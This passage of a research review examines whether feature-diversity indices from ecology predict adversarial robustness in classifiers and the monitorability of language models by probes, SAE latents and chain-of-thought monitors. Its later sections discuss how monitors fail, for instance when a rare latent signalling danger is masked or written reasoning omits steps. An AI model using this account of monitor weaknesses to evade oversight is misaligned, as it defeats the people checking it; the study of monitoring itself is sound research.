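To summarise each network in one number, Bereska and colleagues fitted a line to each layer's F against training strength, divided the slope by the original F, and averaged the results across layers, weighting each layer by its number of parameters. For the ResNets, this average rose steeply with width (p = 0.004), although the trend is based on only four widths. The weighting also matters a lot because each stage of a ResNet-18 has about four times as many parameters as the one before, so the last of the four stages contributes roughly three quarters of the weight. An unweighted average would give the early layers, where F fell, much more influence.

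The direction of the ResNet trend is easier to trust than its size. At double width, the normalised slope approached 80, which would mean a 25-fold increase in F at a strength of 0.3, but the largest increase the paper describes is fourfold. This is possibly because the CIFAR-10 attacks were weaker than the listed strengths. They took ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.08 from its starting point.

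The fitted lines also combine measurements of F on clean and attacked images. This adds data points but not independent networks, so the tests may overstate significance. Bereska and colleagues attacked each network at the strength used to train it, so pooling also mixes changes in the network with changes in its inputs. Attacks can change which latents fire even if the network stays the same. In the last stage of ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. F on clean images alone is therefore a better measure of the effect of training.

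Some patterns remain unexplained. With three classes, F often followed an inverted U, rising at a training strength of 0.1 and falling below its original value at 0.3. The gap between clean and attacked images also varied unpredictably. Bereska and colleagues do not report these networks' accuracy on clean or attacked images. Strong adversarial training can prevent a small network from learning its task properly, which could lower F without making the network more robust. This might explain the drop in F at 0.3 and some of the losses in narrow networks.

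### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the attacks themselves, using a synthetic task in which each input contains some evidence for every class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through a narrow layer, so the directions for the classes overlap.

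Because the network is linear, the best attack can be calculated exactly. To turn class j into class k, the attacker should change each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and wₖ − wⱼ, the difference between the two class directions. Attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched this prediction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

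They also varied the number of classes at two widths and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each row compares networks of equal width, but the task gets harder from left to right. In the first row, the number of classes rises from two to eight. Difficulty alone can't explain the results, because accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% for eight classes in two. Those two networks have roughly the same number of classes but different widths. In this design, changing the number of classes per dimension also changes either the task or the width.

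The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 has either (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71). In the first case, the best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. In the second, it changes that evidence more than the evidence for either of the other classes. If the classes are equally common, every Hill number is 3 in both cases. A similarity-sensitive index that uses squared cosines can't distinguish the cases either.

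The arrangement of feature directions also affects whether an attack on one network works on another. When the classes in the synthetic data were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their feature directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then added narrow layers to vision transformers, a type of image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the side effects of attacks on other classes correlated strongly with the overlaps when the layer had two dimensions (0.89) but only weakly when it had ten (0.16).

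The success of the attacks hardly depended on the overlaps, though. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. So about 20% of the originally correct answers stayed correct under attack in the narrowest network, and about 15% in the widest.

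Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images improved with width. But reducing overlap in this layer fivefold brought almost no protection, which is evidence against that overlap being the main cause of vulnerability. Attacks may have exploited superposition in earlier layers, or some other weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is *sufficient* for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

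### Whether the results conflict

The studies changed and measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Sparsity of the data | Damage from attacks | Rose with features per dimension, apart from one dip |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Adversarial training | Features per dimension | Fell |
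| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Adversarial training | SAE reconstruction error | Fell |
| Bereska and colleagues, classifiers | Adversarial training | Effective features, F | Rose or fell, depending on task and width |
| Stevinson and colleagues, synthetic task | Classes per dimension | Accuracy under attack | Fell as classes per dimension rose |
| Stevinson and colleagues, vision transformers | Width of one layer | Accuracy under attack | Hardly changed |

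Adversarial training lowered both of Gorton and Lewis's measures but sometimes raised F. These results can all be correct because features per dimension depends on how many directions a network represents, while F also depends on how evenly the activation is spread over them. Suppose a layer has ten features with the same shares as the dominated forest, so that F is 1.65. If adversarial training removes five features and makes the other five equally active, F rises to 5, although the number of features per dimension halves.

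F and the reconstruction error can also move in opposite directions. For example, a network might activate the same 40 orthogonal features equally on every image. Its F is 40, and an SAE limited to 32 active latents has to leave out a fifth of the signal. A second network might have 200 orthogonal features and activate a different set of 20 on each image. Its F is 200 if all are used equally, but the same SAE limit does not prevent perfect reconstruction. The second network has five times as many features as measured by F, but its reconstruction error can be lower, which would make it seem to have less superposition.

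The disagreement is about interpretation. Bereska and colleagues treat F divided by the number of neurons as the amount of superposition, while Gorton and Lewis treat reconstruction error as a sign of it. Neither quantity measures overlap directly. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that the link's importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

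A toy network has to reproduce a fixed list of 100 features, so adversarial training can only make it drop features, whereas an image classifier can learn new ones. Elimadi's explanation covers only the dropping, so it can't by itself account for the networks in which F doubled.

### Cause, side effect and prediction

The best-supported claim is that training a network for robustness changes its feature count. Researchers have found such changes in toy networks and several kinds of classifier, but whether the count rises or falls depends on the network and the measure.

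Adversarial training could make a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels and alter the feature count F as a side effect, so changing F by itself would not necessarily change robustness. Similarly, fertilising a meadow often raises its yield and lowers its number of species, but removing species would not necessarily raise the yield. Testing whether F affects robustness requires changing the features by some means other than adversarial training. The experiments on sparsity and on classes per dimension did this in synthetic networks, where more overlap made the networks more vulnerable, but in the vision transformers a large change in overlap made almost no difference to vulnerability.

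A third claim is that the count predicts robustness among networks not trained for it. This is the claim that matters for using F as a warning sign, and it could be true even if features have no causal effect on robustness. In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to the type of attack Elhage and colleagues used. But those networks were trained on data of different sparsity, and one would expect two classifiers trained on the same images to differ much less. None of these studies reports the correlation for image classifiers. Bereska and colleagues measured F in many networks without adversarial training, so they would need only those networks' accuracy under attack to make a first estimate.

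### A test at fixed width and equal accuracy

A proper test of whether F predicts robustness would compare networks with the same architecture, width and training data, none of them adversarially trained. Researchers would keep only networks with nearly equal accuracy on clean images, since a network that has learned less may have both fewer features and different robustness. They would rescale the activations, train several SAEs per network with identical settings, and calculate F from clean images alone. Three networks would be far too few, because detecting a correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 47.

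Random starting points alone may not make F vary enough. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, might help. Stevinson and colleagues used it in vision transformers of fixed width to reduce the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of a representation's variance from 29 to 6. But weight decay may also affect robustness independently of F, so the researchers should also check whether F predicts robustness among networks with the same weight decay.

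Robustness also needs a finer measure than accuracy at one attack strength, because ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attack, which makes them hard to compare. Measuring the smallest change that makes a network misclassify each image would separate them better. The search for that change should not rely only on gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where most ReLUs were off, even though attacks calculated from the weights succeeded.

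Testing the causal claim requires a different experiment, one that reduces the overlap between features without widening the layer or losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces superposition in a trained network while preserving its capabilities. In the nearest attempt, Stevinson and colleagues trained a synthetic network while forcing one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. To test robustness, researchers would have to apply the same constraint to many features in a real classifier and compare it with a second classifier that lost as much accuracy from an unrelated constraint.

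## Whether feature diversity predicts monitorability

A feature count that fails to predict robustness could still predict monitorability, because a monitor only has to read a network's features, not keep the network working. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from the agent's latent state. This state can be the model's activations or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

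A monitor can fail because the latent state lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret it. The latent state doesn't have to contain everything, though. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. A monitor that can supply this fact itself can still follow the working.

### Activations and written reasoning

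Activation monitors usually use linear probes or SAE latents. A linear probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples, for instance by taking the average activation on texts with a property and subtracting the average on texts without it. The monitor raises an alarm when an activation's projection onto this direction exceeds a cut-off. An SAE latent already has a direction, so researchers only have to choose the latent and the cut-off.

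Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, discuss automated systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious or harmful actions. They give two reasons why this can work. A model can't finish hard tasks without writing down intermediate steps. On easier tasks it may write them down anyway, but this tendency is less dependable. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave out some of the relevant reasoning.

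Guan and colleagues score monitors with g-mean², the share of true cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly ignores. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and ignores 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. In their intervention tests, they change the model's input, check that its behaviour changes, and see whether the monitor can infer this from the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to rate the reasoning for legibility and "coverage". Coverage here means that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer, which is unrelated to coverage in ecology.

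Feature indices describe a layer's activations, so they are directly relevant only to monitors that read activations. How much a model writes also depends on the task, the prompt and the training. For example, a model's weights and SAE are the same whether a user asks for a one-word answer or a full explanation, but only the explanation gives a text monitor much to read. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, although *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as an ordinary Gemma model despite writing less.

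What a model represents can also differ from what it writes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which features in Gemma 2 2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Deleting the roughly 190 features that contributed only to the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token on every prompt but left the average score at 101.8. These results are partly due to how the researchers chose the features, and the experiment tested only one token, not a chain of thought. Still, a monitor that reads activations and one that reads text may depend on largely different features.

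### The nearest measurements

No published study seems to have correlated an ecological index of a network's features with how well monitors work on that network. A few studies have compared related quantities with probe accuracy.

The clearest positive result comes from image models. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) calculated a version of effective rank that uses singular values instead of variances, and compared it with the accuracy of linear probes on 110 networks trained without labels by five methods. Among networks trained by the same method, those with higher rank usually had more accurate probes, even on types of images they had not seen in training. But in one comparison, which tested classification of car models, the network with the highest rank was not the most accurate. They conclude that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance,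 and advise against using rank to compare networks trained by different methods.

Results for language models are harder to interpret. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the entropy of each layer's activations in Pythia-410M with performance on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The association is strong, but the statistic used, distance correlation, doesn't show its direction. In Pythia models the entropy dips in the middle layers, which are often best for these tasks, so less diverse layers may do better. The layers also belong to one network, so they are no more independent than successive versions of a network during training.

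Palit and colleagues came closest to predicting how well a monitor works. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at 25 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each probe, they drew a graph of the features contributing to its score and calculated 35 statistics of the graph. Together these statistics predicted the probes' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91. Where probes were more accurate, influence tended to be less evenly spread, with a few features accounting for most of it. This pattern was clearest for toxicity, and weaker for truthfulness and in a smaller Llama model.

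The correlation of 0.91 probably overstates how well the method would work on a new concept. Palit and colleagues tested predictions on layers left out of the training data, but the training data could include neighbouring layers for the same concept. From the intermediate layers onwards, the graphs of neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, so the prediction may often have been an interpolation between two known values. Leaving out a whole concept or a whole network would be a stricter test.

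Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs disagrees on whether feature diversity helps or hurts. Image classifiers tend towards "neural collapse", in which the last layer maps all images of a class to nearly the same point. With ten classes, the points span only nine dimensions, so the layer has a low effective rank. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that compact, well-separated classes generally make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. But *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites an observation by Haas and colleagues that representations close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate. Both could be right, because an unfamiliar image is easy to detect if it lands between tight clusters but undetectable if the layer has discarded whatever made it unusual and places it inside one.

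### Interference depends on the decoder

A high feature count could make monitoring harder because overlapping features interfere with one another's readouts. How much this matters depends on the decoder, the procedure that turns activations back into feature values. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the activation is their difference:

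h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out, which has probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance the decoder explains is

1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

If p is 1%, this is about 99%. A linear decoder can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. Half of the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so the squared correlation between f₁ and h is 1/2, however rare the features are. The best linear decoder therefore leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction between activations that are a linear function of the features and features that a linear probe can recover.

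However, a monitor usually only has to detect whether a feature is present, not recover its exact value. A linear probe that flags f₁ when h exceeds 0.5 never raises a false alarm, and it detects f₁ whenever f₂ is absent, which is 99% of the time if p is 1%. Its g-mean² is therefore 0.99, although the linear decoder explains only half the variance. The threshold removes the interference, much as the ReLU does.

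A third feature makes detection harder. Suppose it contributes 0.5 to h when active and is a hundred times rarer than the other two. A linear probe with a cut-off of 0.25 catches 99% of its occurrences but also flags f₁. The probe's g-mean² is still 0.98, but about 99% of its alarms are false because f₁ is much more common. A nonlinear monitor that flags only values between 0.25 and 0.75 would avoid nearly all of these false alarms. Interference is therefore most harmful when the monitored feature is rare, the probe is linear and a common feature pushes the readout in the same direction.

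Total richness may matter less than the number of features active at once. Shi and colleagues review bounds on how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read any combination of k active features out of d. At a fixed error, the required width grows roughly with k² but only with the logarithm of d. Going from 10,000 features to a million increases the width by about half, while going from 50 active features to 100 roughly quadruples it. If a decoder searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, the required width grows only about linearly with k. These bounds assume a well-designed arrangement of feature directions, which a trained network may not have.

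The average number of active latents per token is a better guide to monitorability than richness or F, because those measures ignore which latents fire together. But many SAEs fix this number in advance, so comparing it across networks requires an SAE type that lets it vary.

Some concepts stay readable in very narrow layers. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trained linear probes on a language model and on smaller models trained to imitate it. The probes detected six properties of a text, such as whether it was in French, contained code or was about sports. In a model only 128 dimensions wide, their accuracy differed from that in the original model by 1.27 percentage points on average. But these properties are broad, and the researchers averaged the activations over the whole text, which reduces interference that varies from token to token. This averaging would not help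 detect a property that appears on a single token.

### Several readouts

Redundancy could help a monitor that can read the same concept in several places, provided that it combines the readouts and their errors are partly independent. Errors from probes at neighbouring layers may not be independent enough, since the graphs that Palit and colleagues drew for such layers were so similar.

The readouts also have to depend on different clues. In the truthfulness data, one of the most informative features responded to names of cities and countries, because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. Several readouts of this feature would agree with each other and could all fail on false statements about chemistry. Redundancy would then make the monitor seem more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

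### Probes and latents as detectors

Even when coverage is high, a monitor that reads latents may lack the ones it needs. A linear probe avoids this problem because researchers can fit it directly to labelled examples, without a catalogue of latents.

Supervised probes have generally done better than SAE latents at detecting concepts that researchers can name in advance. In a comparison reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Five supervised methods trained on small synthetic datasets outperformed SAE latents, with linear probes and difference-in-means directions among the best. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues had to use an SAE trained on a different version of the model, which may have disadvantaged the latents.

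Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help more when labelled data are poor, in four settings: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the data. Probes trained on SAE latents did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets, but worse on average in all four. Combining both kinds of probe did not consistently help.

A latent can also be useless as a detector even if its direction is right. In a synthetic test by Bal, 22 latents closely matched the directions of known features, but two of them never activated when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, as many as 17 failed this way. Matching latents by cosine similarity would count all of these as recovered features.

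An SAE's advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, included latents that seemed to respond to deception and to vulnerabilities in code. These were selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how well the latents detect anything. Low coverage is therefore a serious concern mainly for this open-ended search, and less so for a monitor with a known target.

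### One rare feature

An index describes the whole population of latents, while a monitor may need just one, and that one may be very rare. Suppose a latent has a share ε of total activation, and the other latents have entropy H′ among themselves. The total entropy is

H = (1 − ε)H′ − ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

If ε is one millionth, the last two terms add up to 0.0000148. Removing the latent therefore lowers F, the Hill number of order 1, by at most 1.5 parts in 100,000. For Pythia-70M, where Bereska and colleagues reported an F of 5,600, F would fall by only about 0.03. If this latent were the only sign that a model was about to do something dangerous, removing it would leave a monitor unable to detect the danger but would hardly change the index.

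A lower order gives rare latents more weight but doesn't solve the problem. At order 0, removing the rare latent lowers a richness of 21,000 by one, as removing any other latent would. Every Hill number stays the same if two latents exchange their shares, so no order can show whether the rare latent represents a dangerous intention or an unusual punctuation mark.

This objection rules out using an index to certify a particular monitor, but it is weaker against the claim that an index predicts the *average* success of monitors for many concepts. Knowing that a forest is diverse is little help in predicting whether it contains one particular orchid, but diverse forests may still contain more of the orchids on a long list. A prediction about averages would be most useful where labelled examples are scarce, because with enough of them researchers can simply test the monitor. The scarcity of labelled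 examples is also why Garrido and colleagues developed their measure.

Weighting latents by causal effect would make some rare ones count for more. In the earlier example of three latents, the one for refusing a request had 1% of the firings but 70% of the effect. But the features that supported the toxicity probe had almost no effect on the next token, so they would count for almost nothing if weighted by that effect. Measuring the effect on the behaviour of interest would avoid this, but it requires examples of that behaviour, which the researcher could use to train a probe instead.

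Another reply is to measure redundancy separately for each concept. A researcher could train several probes for one concept, each on a different set of neurons or latents, and use the correlations between their errors to calculate how many independent readouts they provide. This measures redundancy for the concept being monitored, so the objection about populations doesn't apply. It also requires labelled examples, but it could help distinguish between two monitors that are equally accurate, since the one with more independent readouts might hold up better on new data. The toxicity results suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and redundancy. The probes were most accurate where a few features dominated, which may leave few other features to rely on if one of those fails.

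### A decisive study

A study of whether diversity predicts monitorability should compare different networks rather than layers of one network. Researchers could train about 60 small language models with the same architecture, width and data, varying the random starting point and settings such as weight decay. As with robustness, detecting a correlation of 0.4 takes about 47 networks, and each control variable adds roughly one more. Testing 40 concepts in each network would give 2,400 detection scores but only 60 independent values of each index, so the analysis has to treat each network as one observation.

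The researchers should choose one main index before seeing the detection results. Three orders and three definitions of abundance give nine indices, and if these were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level by luck. F per dimension is the obvious choice because Bereska and colleagues have proposed it as a measure of superposition. The similarity-sensitive redundancy ratio, the estimated coverage and the number of latents active per token could be secondary measures. The researchers should also include effective rank as a competing measure that takes little compute and needs no SAE. Each network again needs several SAEs with the same settings.

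The detection tasks should cover what the network does as well as what it reads. For example, a monitor could predict whether the model's next answer will be wrong or whether a hint in the prompt will change it. Guan and colleagues test hints by sampling 30 answers with the hint and 30 without. They point out that even if the hint has no effect, about half of the questions will seem to show a positive effect by chance. They therefore use some of the samples to select questions with a clear effect and score the monitor on the remaining samples. In one evaluation, an apparent fall in monitorability during training was this kind of noise.

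Each concept should have the same number of labelled training examples, and the test examples should come from a different source, so that a probe for truth can't succeed by recognising city names. The researchers should report both g-mean² and the share of alarms that would be correct at the concept's natural frequency. The three-feature example shows how far apart these two scores can be.

Three controls are especially important:

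- *Width.* A wider layer has room for more features and also gives a probe more dimensions to use. The main comparison keeps width fixed, and a second set of networks could vary it.
- *Capability.* A better language model may have both more features and clearer representations of each concept. The researchers should compare networks with similar accuracy at predicting text, or adjust for the difference.
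- *How common the concept is.* Networks may represent common concepts more strongly. The concepts should range from very common to very rare, with separate results for each group, because the objection about rare features predicts that any correlation will weaken as concepts get rarer.

The test is then whether adding the index to these controls improves predictions for networks left out of the analysis. Using three kinds of monitor on the same concepts would help to explain the result:

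| Main obstacle | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Monitor using SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference between features | Poor | Good | Varies with the SAE |
| The layer lacks the information | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| The catalogue is incomplete | Good | Good | Poor |

A correlation would still not show that extra features *cause* a change in monitorability. To test for causation, the researchers could train a second group of networks of the same width on the same English text plus text in ten other languages. These networks would have more to represent, but the English concepts would stay the same. If linear probes for those concepts got worse while nonlinear probes did not, and the networks still predicted English equally well, the likely cause would be interference from the additional features.
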